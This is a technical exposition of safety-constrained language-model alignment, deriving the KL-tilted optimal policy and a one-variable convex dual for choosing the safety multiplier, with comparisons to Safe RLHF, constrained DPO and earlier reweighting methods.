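# Reducing safety-constrained language model alignment to a one-dimensional dual problem

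## Preference training with a safety constraint, and the cost of tuning its multiplier

Safety-constrained alignment trains a language model to be as helpful as possible while its responses meet a minimum average standard of safety. It happens in the last stage of building a chat model, after developers have trained a network to predict text and fine-tuned it on example answers. In this stage they adjust the model using human judgements about which of two responses is better, and helpfulness and safety can conflict. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a user who asks how to become a serial killer. A complete, well-organised answer follows the instruction best, but a refusal that mentions the legal risks is safer. Developers have to decide how much helpfulness to give up for safety, usually by setting a single weight on safety. Finding the right weight has taken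 a lot of computation, because the standard methods search for it while they train the model.

### Scores from pairwise labels

A language model, also called a policy, gives response $y$ to prompt $x$ with probability $\pi(y \mid x)$. The reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, is the policy that supervised fine-tuning produces, before any preference training.

Annotators see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. To turn such choices into numbers, most work uses the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from a 1952 paper on paired comparisons. It assumes that each response has a hidden score, the reward $r(x, y)$, and that the chance of an annotator preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ depends only on the difference:

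$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-t}}.$$

A response has a 50% chance of being preferred over another with the same score, about 73% if it leads by one point, and about 88% if it leads by two. Fitting a reward model means choosing the parameters that make the recorded choices most probable. The reward model is often a copy of the fine-tuned language model with one extra layer that outputs a single number, as *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes.

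Adding to $r$ any quantity that depends only on the prompt doesn't change the preferences the formula predicts, so pairwise labels cannot determine the zero point of $r$.

The safety score $g(x, y)$, which is higher for safer responses, is learned the same way from a second set of labels that record the safer response in each pair. Dai and colleagues fit a cost, which is the safety score with its sign flipped. They had annotators judge helpfulness and safety separately. Agreement between annotators was 69.00% for helpfulness and 66.53% for safety, compared with 61.65% when one label covered both. The resulting scores are still rough. On test pairs from the first round of training, the reward model picked the annotators' choice 78% of the time and the cost model 74%.

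### The KL penalty and DPO

Maximising the learned reward on its own goes wrong. The reward model is accurate only near the kind of text in its training data, and a language model that chases high scores can drift out of that region or collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. Rafailov and colleagues give both as reasons for a penalty on departing from the reference model:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

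Here $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]$ is the average reward over prompts and the policy's responses. The KL divergence is the average of $\ln\big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ over those same responses. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they differ more, and $\beta$ is the amount of reward subtracted per unit of divergence. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually maximizes this objective with proximal policy optimization (PPO). The model generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an update of capped size makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Every step needs new responses from the model being trained.

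Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, does without both the sampling and the separate reward model. The policy that maximises the penalised objective has a closed form (the reference model with each response's probability multiplied by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and renormalised), so one can solve backwards for the reward: $r(x, y)$ equals $\beta \ln\big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula. The log-ratio can then stand in for the reward, and training the weights $\theta$ of the language model comes down to minimising

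$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x, y_+, y_-)}\left[\ln \sigma\left(\beta \ln \frac{\pi_\theta(y_+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_+ \mid x)} - \beta \ln \frac{\pi_\theta(y_- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_- \mid x)}\right)\right],$$

where $y_+$ is the response that annotators preferred and $y_-$ the other one. This is an ordinary classification loss on a fixed dataset. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) credits the method with much simpler implementation and steadier training than reinforcement learning.

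### The constrained problem

With a reward and a safety score in hand, the developer can ask for the most helpful model that is safe enough. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, write "safe enough" as a margin $b$ over the reference model:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[g] \ge b.$$

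Their theory allows several such constraints at once, one for each kind of safety, though their experiments use one.

Other papers use an absolute threshold $\tau$ and require $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[g] \ge \tau$. The two forms are equivalent, with $b = \tau - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[g]$. The margin is better suited to a $g$ with no fixed zero, because a prompt-dependent shift in $g$ adds the same amount to $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[g]$ and $\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[g]$ and cancels. Under a threshold, the same harmless shift changes the problem. Dai and colleagues use a threshold and needed extra labels to fix the zero. Annotators marked each response as safe or unsafe across 14 categories of harm, and the cost model's loss pushes the scores of unsafe responses above zero and those of safe ones below it.

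Both forms constrain an average, so a model can meet the constraint with some quite bad responses if enough good ones offset them. Dai and colleagues started from the stricter demand that every response be safe, but judged it hard to enforce with reinforcement learning and constrained the mean instead. Later researchers have tried to tighten the constraint. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) mentions HC-RLHF, which replaces the average with a high-confidence guarantee, and RAD, which constrains the distribution of costs.

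### What a multiplier does

The textbook treatment of a constraint is to fold it into the objective at a price. The Lagrangian of the problem above is

$$L(\pi, \lambda) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] + \lambda\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[g] - b\big) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The bracketed term is the slack, which is positive when the policy exceeds the margin and negative when it falls short. The multiplier $\lambda \ge 0$ is the weight on the slack, so at $\lambda = 2$ a policy one point short of the margin loses two points of reward.

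Neither $\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[g]$ nor $b$ depends on $\pi$, so for a fixed $\lambda$ neither affects which policy is best, and the problem reduces to ordinary preference training with the combined reward $r + \lambda g$. Because the margin $b$ plays no part in this training, a weight chosen by hand will produce some trade-off between helpfulness and safety, but it would match the one $b$ specifies only by luck. If the weight is too low, the model misses the margin, and if it is too high, the model gives up helpfulness for safety that the developer didn't require. The right value, $\lambda^*$, is the one at which the best policy for the Lagrangian also solves the constrained problem. It depends on $b$, $\beta$ and the scales of both scores, so it is hard to guess.

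In *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Zheng and Sun (2024) trained versions of Llama-2-7B with different weights on safety, requiring an average safety score of at least zero. They scored five responses to each of 2,000 test prompts.

| Model | Weight $\lambda$ | Average reward | Average safety score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | none | 1.78 | −10.63 |
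| DPO for helpfulness | 0 | 6.16 | −12.45 |
| Constrained DPO | 0.4 | 4.26 | 0.58 |
| Constrained DPO | 1 | 2.90 | 9.47 |

On these figures, a threshold of zero requires an average safety score 10.63 points above the fine-tuned model's. At $\lambda = 1$ the model exceeds the threshold by more than nine points, but its reward is 1.36 points lower than at $\lambda = 0.4$. The individual safety scores at $\lambda = 0.4$ have a mean of 0.58 and a spread of 16.70, so a large share of responses presumably score below zero even though the average meets the threshold.

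Dai and colleagues tried seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100. At 5 and above, or at 0.5 and below, one goal improved at the expense of the other. The middle values, 1 and 2, did better, but not as well as a run that adjusted the weight during training. In the exact problem, training at $\lambda^*$ from the start gives the constrained optimum, so a fixed weight is not inferior in principle. The gap has to come from the coarse grid, the behaviour of PPO, or the measure itself, since GPT-4 judged the win rates while the constraint applies to the cost model's scores.

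### Searching for the multiplier during training

The usual remedy adjusts $\lambda$ while the policy trains, raising it when the model is not safe enough and lowering it when the model is safer than the constraint requires. This is a primal-dual method, with the policy as the primal variable and the multiplier as the dual variable. It seeks a saddle point, where $L$ is maximised over policies and minimised over multipliers.

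Safe RLHF, the method of Dai and colleagues, alternates between the two. The current model writes responses, the reward and cost models score them, and PPO updates the language model on a mix of the two signals. The multiplier then moves by

$$\ln \lambda_{k+1} = \ln \lambda_k + \alpha\, \lambda_k\, J_C,$$

where $\alpha$ is a learning rate and $J_C$ is the current shortfall in safety, which the algorithm estimates from a moving average of the cost model's outputs. Working with the logarithm keeps $\lambda$ positive. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), a multi-modal successor, keeps the same update and the same moving average.

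The method did produce safer models. Over three rounds, the share of responses to the evaluation prompts that annotators judged harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. Each round also added new preference data, and the later rounds added new adversarial prompts, so the drop cannot be attributed to the multiplier alone. Tuning $\lambda$ also required setting its starting value and learning rate by hand. The starting value was 1, then 0.5, then 1 again across the rounds, and the learning rate went from 0.01 to 0.04.

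Huang and colleagues point to a weakness in alternating between policy and multiplier updates. Whether $\lambda$ should rise or fall depends on how safe the best policy for the current $\lambda$ would be. PPO has taken only a few steps towards that policy when $\lambda$ changes, so the algorithm measures the safety shortfall on a partly trained policy instead.

Constrained DPO, the method of Liu and colleagues, avoids this by training the policy properly for each $\lambda$, and pays for it in repetition. One pass of the loop runs as follows:

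1. Score the response pairs in the dataset with $r + \lambda g$ and draw new preference labels from the Bradley-Terry formula. Such labels, which come from scores and not from an annotator, are pseudo-preferences.
2. Run a DPO fit on the relabelled data.
3. Sample responses from the new model, estimate by how much it misses or beats the threshold, and move $\lambda$ accordingly.

The algorithm returns the model with the highest reward among those that met the threshold. Liu and colleagues report that a single 40GB GPU suffices, which is a significant hardware saving over PPO. But ten values of $\lambda$ still require ten DPO fits and ten rounds of sampling, and all but one of the models are discarded. Huang and colleagues also note that the update does not prevent $\lambda$ from becoming negative. This can happen when the constraint is already slack at $\lambda = 0$, and a negative weight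 would reward the model for being less safe.

The alternation may also fail to settle. Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, use a toy problem that, in its simplest form, has one number, $u$, moving to increase the product $uv$ while another, $v$, moves to decrease it. The saddle point is at $u = v = 0$. If both take a gradient step of size $\alpha$ at the same time, their distance from the saddle grows by a factor of $\sqrt{1 + \alpha^2}$. With $\alpha = 0.1$, after a hundred steps the pair is about 1.6 times as far from the saddle as it began and is still circling it. Standard guarantees for such methods cover the average of all the iterates, not the last one, which is the model a developer deploys.

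It is less clear how far this carries over to language models. The toy example omits the KL penalty, whose curvature in the policy should damp the circling. Li and colleagues acknowledge this curvature but argue that $L$ is still linear in $\lambda$, so the usual conditions for fast convergence to the saddle point fail. The example shows that alternating updates can oscillate, but not that Safe RLHF does. On their conference poster, Huang and colleagues similarly object that the iterative methods don't certify that the final model is optimal.

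Searching for $\lambda$ before training avoids much of this computation. With the KL penalty, the best policy for every $\lambda$ has a closed form, so one can find $\lambda^*$ by minimising a convex function of one variable, using only scored samples from the reference model. One then trains the language model once, with $r + \lambda^* g$ as the reward.

Huang, Li, Dobriban, Bastani, Hassani and Ding presented the two-stage method at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2024. Work from 2025 and 2026 has both extended and challenged it. Li and colleagues place it in a wider family of Lagrangian methods, alongside a 2025 algorithm by Zhang and co-workers that returns to repeated rounds of training. Zhang and co-workers object that the closed form ranges over all possible policies, and a neural network may be unable to represent the one it picks out.

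## The closed-form policy that a KL penalty gives

The KL penalty gives a formula for the best policy at any given $\lambda$, which the two-stage method needs so that a developer can tell how safe that policy would be without training it. The formula can be derived for one prompt at a time, because the objective is an average over prompts and the policy's distribution over responses can be set separately for each prompt.

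### The best policy for one prompt

We fix a prompt and omit it from the notation. Let $s(y)$ be any score for response $y$. We want the probability distribution $\pi$ that maximises $\mathbb{E}_\pi[s] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$.

1. Start with a candidate. Multiply each response's probability under the reference model by $\exp(s(y)/\beta)$ and divide by the total, so that the results sum to one:

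$$\pi_s(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{s(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{s(y)/\beta}.$$

2. Take logarithms and solve for the score: $s(y) = \beta \ln\big(\pi_s(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\big) + \beta \ln Z$.

3. Average this over the responses of an arbitrary policy $\pi$ and subtract the KL penalty. Both log-ratios contain $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which cancels:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[s] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \beta \ln Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_s).$$

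4. $Z$ doesn't depend on $\pi$, so only the last term matters. A KL divergence is never negative (this follows from $\ln t \le t - 1$ with $t = \pi_s/\pi$) and is zero only when the two distributions coincide. The unique maximiser is therefore $\pi_s$, and the maximum is $\beta \ln Z$.

The maximum equals $\beta \ln Z$ by Donsker and Varadhan's variational formula, which Huang and colleagues use to derive their own closed form. This maximum lies between the reference model's average score and the highest available score.

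Now put $s = r + \lambda g$. With the prompt back in the notation, the result is the tilted policy:

$$\pi_\lambda(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{Z_\lambda(x)} \exp\left(\frac{r(x,y) + \lambda g(x,y)}{\beta}\right).$$

The safety constraint is an average over all prompts, so it couples them, but only through $\lambda$. Once $\lambda$ is fixed, the policy can be optimized separately for each prompt, with the same tradeoff rate between reward and safety throughout.

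As an invented example, suppose a user asks how to pick a lock, and the model has three possible responses. Full instructions have reward 2 and safety −2, a general explanation has 1 and 1, and a refusal has 0 and 2. With $\beta = 1$ the formula gives:

| Policy | Full instructions | General explanation | Refusal | Average reward | Average safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 | 1.30 | −0.30 |
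| $\lambda = 0$ | 0.784 | 0.173 | 0.042 | 1.74 | −1.31 |
| $\lambda = 0.5$ | 0.419 | 0.414 | 0.167 | 1.25 | −0.09 |
| $\lambda = 1$ | 0.119 | 0.528 | 0.352 | 0.77 | 0.99 |

Training for reward alone makes the model less safe than the reference model, as in the experiments of Liu, Zheng and Sun. Raising $\lambda$ first moves probability from the full instructions to the general explanation, then increasingly to the refusal.

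### Shifts that leave the policy unchanged

Adding 5 to the reward of every response to one prompt multiplies both $Z$ and each term in the numerator by $e^{5/\beta}$, so the probabilities stay the same. The same holds for any function of the prompt added to $r$ or $g$, because the extra factor depends only on $x$ and the normalisation cancels it. Pairwise labels determine the scores only up to such a function, so the tilted policy doesn't depend on the part they leave undetermined.

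An absolute safety threshold is still sensitive to shifts in the scores. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (Latham and Moharrami, 2026) uses such a threshold, so the developer must state it on the same calibrated scale as the scores.

Rescaling $r$ or $g$ changes the policy. Doubling $r$ alone has the same effect as halving both $\beta$ and $\lambda$, and doubling $g$ has the same effect as doubling $\lambda$. Multipliers of 0.4 in one paper and 0.75 in another therefore can't be compared unless both papers use the same score models and $\beta$.

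### The closest policy that is safe enough

Step 3 also gives a geometric reading of the constrained problem. Let $\pi_0$ be the tilted policy at $\lambda = 0$, which is the best policy for reward alone. Setting $s = r$ and averaging over prompts gives

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \beta\,\mathbb{E}_x[\ln Z_0(x)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0).$$

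The first term on the right is a constant, so maximising the objective subject to the safety margin is the same as finding the policy closest to $\pi_0$ among those that meet the margin. If $\pi_0$ meets it, $\pi_0$ is the solution and $\lambda^* = 0$. Otherwise the constraint lowers the objective by $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the constrained optimum to $\pi_0$. In the lock example, a margin of about 0.21 over the reference model gives $\lambda^* = 0.5$, and the objective falls from 1.55 to 1.22.

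The exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials, so the tilt splits in two:

$$\pi_\lambda(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, \exp\left(\frac{\lambda g(x,y)}{\beta}\right).$$

Tilting the reference model by reward and then tilting the result by safety gives the same policy as tilting the reference model by both at once.

The KL divergence that defines "closest" here is not symmetric. It averages over the responses of the new policy, so the penalty is fairly small for dropping responses that $\pi_0$ gives often and large for adding responses that $\pi_0$ almost never gives. If $g$ is 1 for a safe response and 0 for an unsafe one, then as $\lambda$ grows, the tilted policy approaches $\pi_0$ with the unsafe responses deleted and the rest scaled up. If a fraction $p$ of the responses of $\pi_0$ to some prompt is safe, deleting the others incurs a penalty of $\beta \ln(1/p)$ on that prompt,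 which is about $2.3\beta$ when one response in ten is safe and about $6.9\beta$ when one in a thousand is.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the same identity as a Bayesian update in which the reference model is the prior, $\exp(r/\beta)$ is the evidence, and the tilted policy is the posterior. They argue that this separates choosing the wrong target distribution from approximating the right one badly, two failures that ordinary reinforcement learning conflates. Choosing $\lambda$ is part of choosing the target, so a developer can get it right or wrong before any training begins. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) contains the same proof for sequences of states that an agent passes through, so the argument isn't limited to single responses.

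### What the formula assumes

The derivation divides by $\beta$, so $\beta$ has to be positive. As $\beta$ shrinks, the tilt gets steeper. In the lock example with $\lambda = 0$, the full instructions are less than five times as likely as the general explanation at $\beta = 1$, but about 37,000 times as likely at $\beta = 0.1$. As $\beta$ approaches zero, all the probability goes to the highest-scoring response. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse and stress that a better reward model would not prevent it, because even with a perfect reward and perfect exploration, maximising reward without the KL term penalises a model for giving any answer but the best one.

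In the constrained problem, setting $\beta = 0$ also means that the optimal $\lambda$ may not determine the policy. In the lock example, the best response is then the full instructions for $\lambda$ below 1/3, the general explanation between 1/3 and 1, and the refusal above 1, so average safety jumps from −2 to 1 to 2. A developer who wants an average of exactly 0 needs a mixture of one-third full instructions and two-thirds general explanation. The two responses tie at $\lambda = 1/3$, so every mixture of them maximizes the Lagrangian, and $\lambda$ alone does not identify the right one. With any positive $\beta$, the best policy is unique and changes smoothly with $\lambda$, so $\lambda^*$ determines it.

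The maximisation also ranges over all policies, not over the weights of a network, and a given network may be unable to represent the tilted policy, as Korbak and colleagues point out. The formula gives the ratio between the probabilities of two responses, but sampling from it directly would require $Z_\lambda(x)$, a sum over every possible response. A language model writes one token at a time, and the tilted probability of the next token depends on the scores of all the ways the text could continue. Latham and Moharrami assume exact access to the tilted policy in their guarantees, which they describe as tractable for a finite list of candidate responses but a substantial assumption for unrestricted text generation.

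Training can also end far from the tilted policy. For one baseline in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020) used PPO with a KL penalty to train GPT-2 to write very positive text. Two texts made up about 80% of 10,000 samples. The optimisation caused this collapse, because the tilted policy would have kept the relative frequencies of positive texts as they were in GPT-2. The reward was 1 for a positive text and 0 otherwise, so the tilt multiplies the probability of every positive text by the same factor.

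The tilted policy never gives a response that the reference model never gives, because multiplying a probability of zero by any factor gives zero. A policy that did would incur an infinite penalty. Neural language models normally give every string some positive probability, but it can be extremely small. A response with probability one in a billion needs a lead of about $21\beta$ in $r + \lambda g$ to become as likely as a response that the reference model gives almost every time. At $\beta = 1$ that is a very large gap between scores, while at $\beta = 0.1$ it is about two points. Latham and Moharrami assume that the reference model gives every response some probability. They add that this does not ensure good statistical coverage, since the preference data can still contain very little information about some differences between responses.

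Huang and colleagues show that a wider family of penalties, the $f$-divergences, also turns the inner maximisation into a convex minimisation. In general, one auxiliary number per prompt must still be found numerically. With the KL divergence, that number has an explicit solution, and substituting it gives $\beta \ln Z$. The split into a reward tilt and a safety tilt relies on the exponential, so it is specific to the KL case.

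### Earlier versions of the idea

Researchers had used exponential reweighting with a precomputed multiplier well before 2024, in robotics and in text generation. In *Relative Entropy Policy Search*, Peters, Mülling and Altün (2010) maximised a reinforcement learning agent's expected reward under a hard limit on the KL divergence between its new behaviour and the observed data, so that it could improve without moving too far from the data it had learned from. The solution reweights the observed behaviour by $\exp(\delta/\eta)$, where $\delta$ is the advantage of an action given estimates of future reward, and $\eta$ corresponds to $\beta$. The method finds $\eta$, together with the parameters of the estimates of future reward, by minimising a convex function with a standard optimiser.

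The method has no safety constraint, and the agent repeats the cycle after collecting new data. Its results depended on the starting policy, as one would expect from the formula. In a simulated table-tennis task, learning could stall at a success rate of about 39% from a starting policy that succeeded about 24% of the time, while a better starting policy led to rates of up to about 59%.

Khalifa and colleagues brought the approach to language models. Their method takes a set of features of a text, such as whether a biography is about a woman, and a target for the average of each. It then looks for the distribution that hits the targets while staying as close as possible to the original model. The solution is the original model multiplied by $\exp(\sum_i \lambda_i \phi_i)$, where $\phi_i$ is a feature and $\lambda_i$ its weight. The weights come first:

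1. Sample a batch of texts from the original model.
2. Weight each text by $\exp(\sum_i \lambda_i \phi_i)$ and compute the weighted average of each feature.
3. Adjust the weights until these averages match the targets.

A second algorithm then trains a network to imitate the resulting distribution. MoCAN, the version of the 2024 method that uses reward and safety scores, has the same two-stage order. If $\pi_0$ replaces the original model and the safety score is the only feature, the problem is the projection described above, except that the average must equal a target instead of being allowed to exceed it. There is no reward, and the weights can take either sign.

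Their experiments also show how far a trained network can end up from the distribution it is supposed to copy. A version of GPT-2 trained on Wikipedia biographies wrote about women 7.4% of the time. A model trained to raise that share to 50% reached only about 36%. Some of the shortfall may come from the weight, because the search for it stopped once the squared error fell below 0.01, which allows a predicted share as low as 40%. The rest must come from sampling error or from training the network.

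Liu, Cen and colleagues (2022), in *Constrained Variational Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, added the safety constraint. Their algorithm, CVPO, trains simulated robots to drive in circles or reach goals while keeping the expected cost of unsafe events below a threshold. In each round it computes a target policy,

$$q^*(a \mid s) \propto \pi_i(a \mid s)\, \exp\left(\frac{Q_r(s,a) - \lambda^* Q_c(s,a)}{\eta^*}\right),$$

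where $s$ is now the robot's state, $a$ an action, $\pi_i$ the current policy, and $Q_r$ and $Q_c$ the expected future reward and cost. Apart from the sign convention for cost, this is the tilted policy, with the current policy as the reference. The pair $(\eta^*, \lambda^*)$ minimises a convex function of two variables. A supervised fit then trains the network towards $q^*$. For a given level of reward, the robots accumulated between 100 and 1,000 times fewer constraint violations than those trained with earlier methods that learn only from fresh data.

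CVPO has to repeat this in every round because $Q_r$ and $Q_c$ depend on how the robot will behave later, so they change with the policy. In language-model alignment, a complete response counts as a single action, and its reward and safety scores don't depend on the policy that wrote it. Solving for $\lambda$ once is therefore enough, at least when the training step can reach the tilted policy. CVPO also replaces the KL penalty with a hard limit, because the scale of rewards varies from task to task, and this leaves two variables to solve for. Huang and colleagues keep $\beta$ fixed, so with a single safety constraint they only need to find $\lambda$.

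The exponential form and the idea of solving for the weights first both predate 2024, although Huang and colleagues introduce their closed-form dual function with the words "Perhaps surprisingly" and cite none of these three papers. They added the combination of a learned reward with safety margins measured against the reference model, a single DPO-style preference fit as the training step, and a version that needs no score models.

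## The dual problem in one multiplier

Substituting the tilted policy into the Lagrangian leaves a function of $\lambda$ alone, and its lowest point over $\lambda \ge 0$ is $\lambda^*$.

### The dual function

Let $h(x,y) = g(x,y) - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[g] - b$. The average of $h$ over a policy's responses is the policy's slack, so the Lagrangian is $L(\pi, \lambda) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[r + \lambda h] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$. For a fixed $\lambda$ this is the penalised objective with the score $s = r + \lambda h$, whose maximum for one prompt is $\beta \ln Z$. Averaging over prompts gives the dual function:

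$$D(\lambda) = \max_\pi L(\pi, \lambda) = \beta\, \mathbb{E}_x \ln \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\exp\left(\frac{r(x,y) + \lambda h(x,y)}{\beta}\right)\right].$$

The maximiser is still $\pi_\lambda$, because $h$ differs from $g$ only by a constant.

The margin can be separated from the rest:

$$D(\lambda) = F(\lambda) - \lambda\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[g] + b\big), \qquad F(\lambda) = \beta\,\mathbb{E}_x \ln Z_\lambda(x).$$

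$F$ doesn't depend on $b$. A developer who changes the margin only subtracts a different straight line from the same curve.

Each value of $D$ is an upper limit on what the constrained problem can achieve. Write $J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$ for the objective, and suppose $\pi$ meets the margin, so that its slack is at least zero. Then for any $\lambda \ge 0$,

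$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi) + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_\pi[h] = L(\pi, \lambda) \le D(\lambda).$$

The lowest point of $D$ gives the tightest of these limits.

For a fixed policy $\pi$, the Lagrangian is a straight line in $\lambda$, with height $J(\pi)$ at $\lambda = 0$ and slope equal to the policy's slack. $D(\lambda)$ is the height of the highest of these lines at $\lambda$. If $\lambda$ lies between $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$, the line that is highest at $\lambda$ is no higher than $D$ at $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$, so at $\lambda$ it is no higher than the chord joining those two values of $D$. $D$ is therefore convex, since it never rises above its chords.

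By Huang and colleagues' definition, $D$ is a pointwise maximum of affine functions, so it is convex. In their appendix, they reach the same conclusion but mistakenly call $D$ a pointwise minimum, which would be concave.

### Slope and curvature

Differentiating the formula for $D$ brings down a factor $h/\beta$ inside the inner average, and the chain rule puts the exponential average in the denominator:

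$$D'(\lambda) = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{(r + \lambda h)/\beta}\, h\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{(r + \lambda h)/\beta}\big]}\right] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\lambda}[h].$$

The ratio is the average of $h$ under $\pi_\lambda$, since reweighting the reference model's responses by the tilt gives $\pi_\lambda$. So the slope of $D$ at $\lambda$ is the slack of the policy that training with weight $\lambda$ would ideally produce. If the slope is negative, this policy would miss the margin and the weight has to go up.

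Differentiating the ratio once more gives, for each prompt, the average of $h^2$ minus the square of the average of $h$, divided by $\beta$. Since $h$ and $g$ have the same variance,

$$D''(\lambda) = \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\mathrm{Var}_{y \sim \pi_\lambda(\cdot \mid x)}\big(g(x,y)\big)\Big] \ge 0.$$

This proves convexity a second time and gives the rate at which average safety rises with $\lambda$. The rate depends only on how much safety scores vary among responses to the same prompt. If all answers to any one prompt score alike, no weight can change the average, even if some prompts get safe answers and others unsafe ones, because the tilt moves probability only between answers to the same prompt.

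An upper bound on the curvature helps in choosing step sizes. A quantity confined to an interval of width $w$ has variance at most $w^2/4$, because it always lies within $w/2$ of the midpoint. If no safety score exceeds $G$ in absolute value, the width is at most $2G$ and the variance at most $G^2$, so $D''(\lambda) \le G^2/\beta$. Latham and Moharrami prove this bound and a sharper one that uses the range of scores for each prompt, $\frac{1}{4\beta}\mathbb{E}_x[(\max_y g - \min_y g)^2]$. The sharper bound is also unaffected by prompt-dependent shifts in $g$, which pairwise labels don't determine.

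Huang and colleagues print the constant as $G/\beta$, which cannot be right in general because doubling all the safety scores doubles $G$ but quadruples the variance. If a policy gives two responses with scores $-4$ and $4$ equally often, the variance is 16, while $G$ is 4. The printed constant is valid when $G$ is at most 1, but $G$ is larger in their experiments. They predict an average safety gain of 5.39 over the reference model at $\lambda = 2$, which is possible only if the safety scores of two responses to some prompt differ by at least that much, so $G$ is at least about 2.7. The error also affects the step size for gradient descent below.

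### Strict feasibility and strong duality

The constrained problem and the minimisation of $D$ optimise the same Lagrangian over the policy and $\lambda$, but in opposite orders. The constrained problem fixes the policy first, then minimises $L$ over $\lambda \ge 0$. If the policy misses the margin, raising $\lambda$ drives $L$ down without limit. If it meets the margin, $\lambda = 0$ gives the lowest value, which is the policy's objective. The dual problem fixes $\lambda$ first, then maximises $L$ over policies. Under strong duality, both orders give the same value.

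The condition for this is strict feasibility, under which some policy exceeds the margin. The safest policy gives only the safest responses to every prompt, so the highest margin that any policy can reach is

$$b_{\max} = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\max_y g(x,y)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[g],$$

and strict feasibility says that $b < b_{\max}$. The maximum has to range over responses that the reference model can give, since any others incur an infinite penalty. Any margin below zero is strictly feasible, because the reference model itself exceeds it.

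With one constraint, strong duality follows directly from the slope formula. As $\lambda$ grows, the tilted policy concentrates on the safest responses, so $D'(\lambda)$ rises towards $b_{\max} - b$, which is positive. There are two cases.

- If $D'(0) \ge 0$, the policy trained for reward alone already meets the margin. The slope never decreases, so the lowest point of $D$ over $\lambda \ge 0$ is at $\lambda^* = 0$.
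- If $D'(0) < 0$, the slope starts negative and ends positive, so it is zero at some finite $\lambda^* > 0$. There the tilted policy meets the margin exactly.

Either the multiplier or the slack is zero, so the term $\lambda^*\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\lambda^*}}[h]$ is zero and $D(\lambda^*) = J(\pi_{\lambda^*})$. Since $D(\lambda^*)$ is an upper bound on $J$ for every policy that meets the margin, no such policy has a higher $J$ than $\pi_{\lambda^*}$. Huang and colleagues take strong duality from earlier work on safe reinforcement learning, which also covers the case of several constraints.

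The argument also shows that any weight $\lambda > 0$ picked by hand gives the constrained optimum for one margin, namely the safety gain that $\pi_\lambda$ achieves. The developer can find this margin from the slope of $F$.

If the margin $b$ rises by a small amount $\Delta$, the best achievable objective falls by about $\lambda^* \Delta$, because $b$ enters $D$ only through the term $-\lambda b$. Economists call such a multiplier a shadow price.

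The constrained optimum is unique because the KL penalty is strictly convex in the policy. Huang and colleagues prove that the multiplier is also unique under the extra condition that the prompt-averaged variance of $g$ is positive at the optimum. With one constraint, strict feasibility is enough. If $g$ varies among the responses to a non-negligible share of prompts, then $D''$ is positive everywhere and $D$ has a single minimiser. Otherwise, no policy changes the average safety score and $b_{\max} = 0$, so strict feasibility requires the margin $b$ to be negative. The slope of $D$ is then the positive constant $-b$, and the only minimiser is $\lambda^* = 0$.

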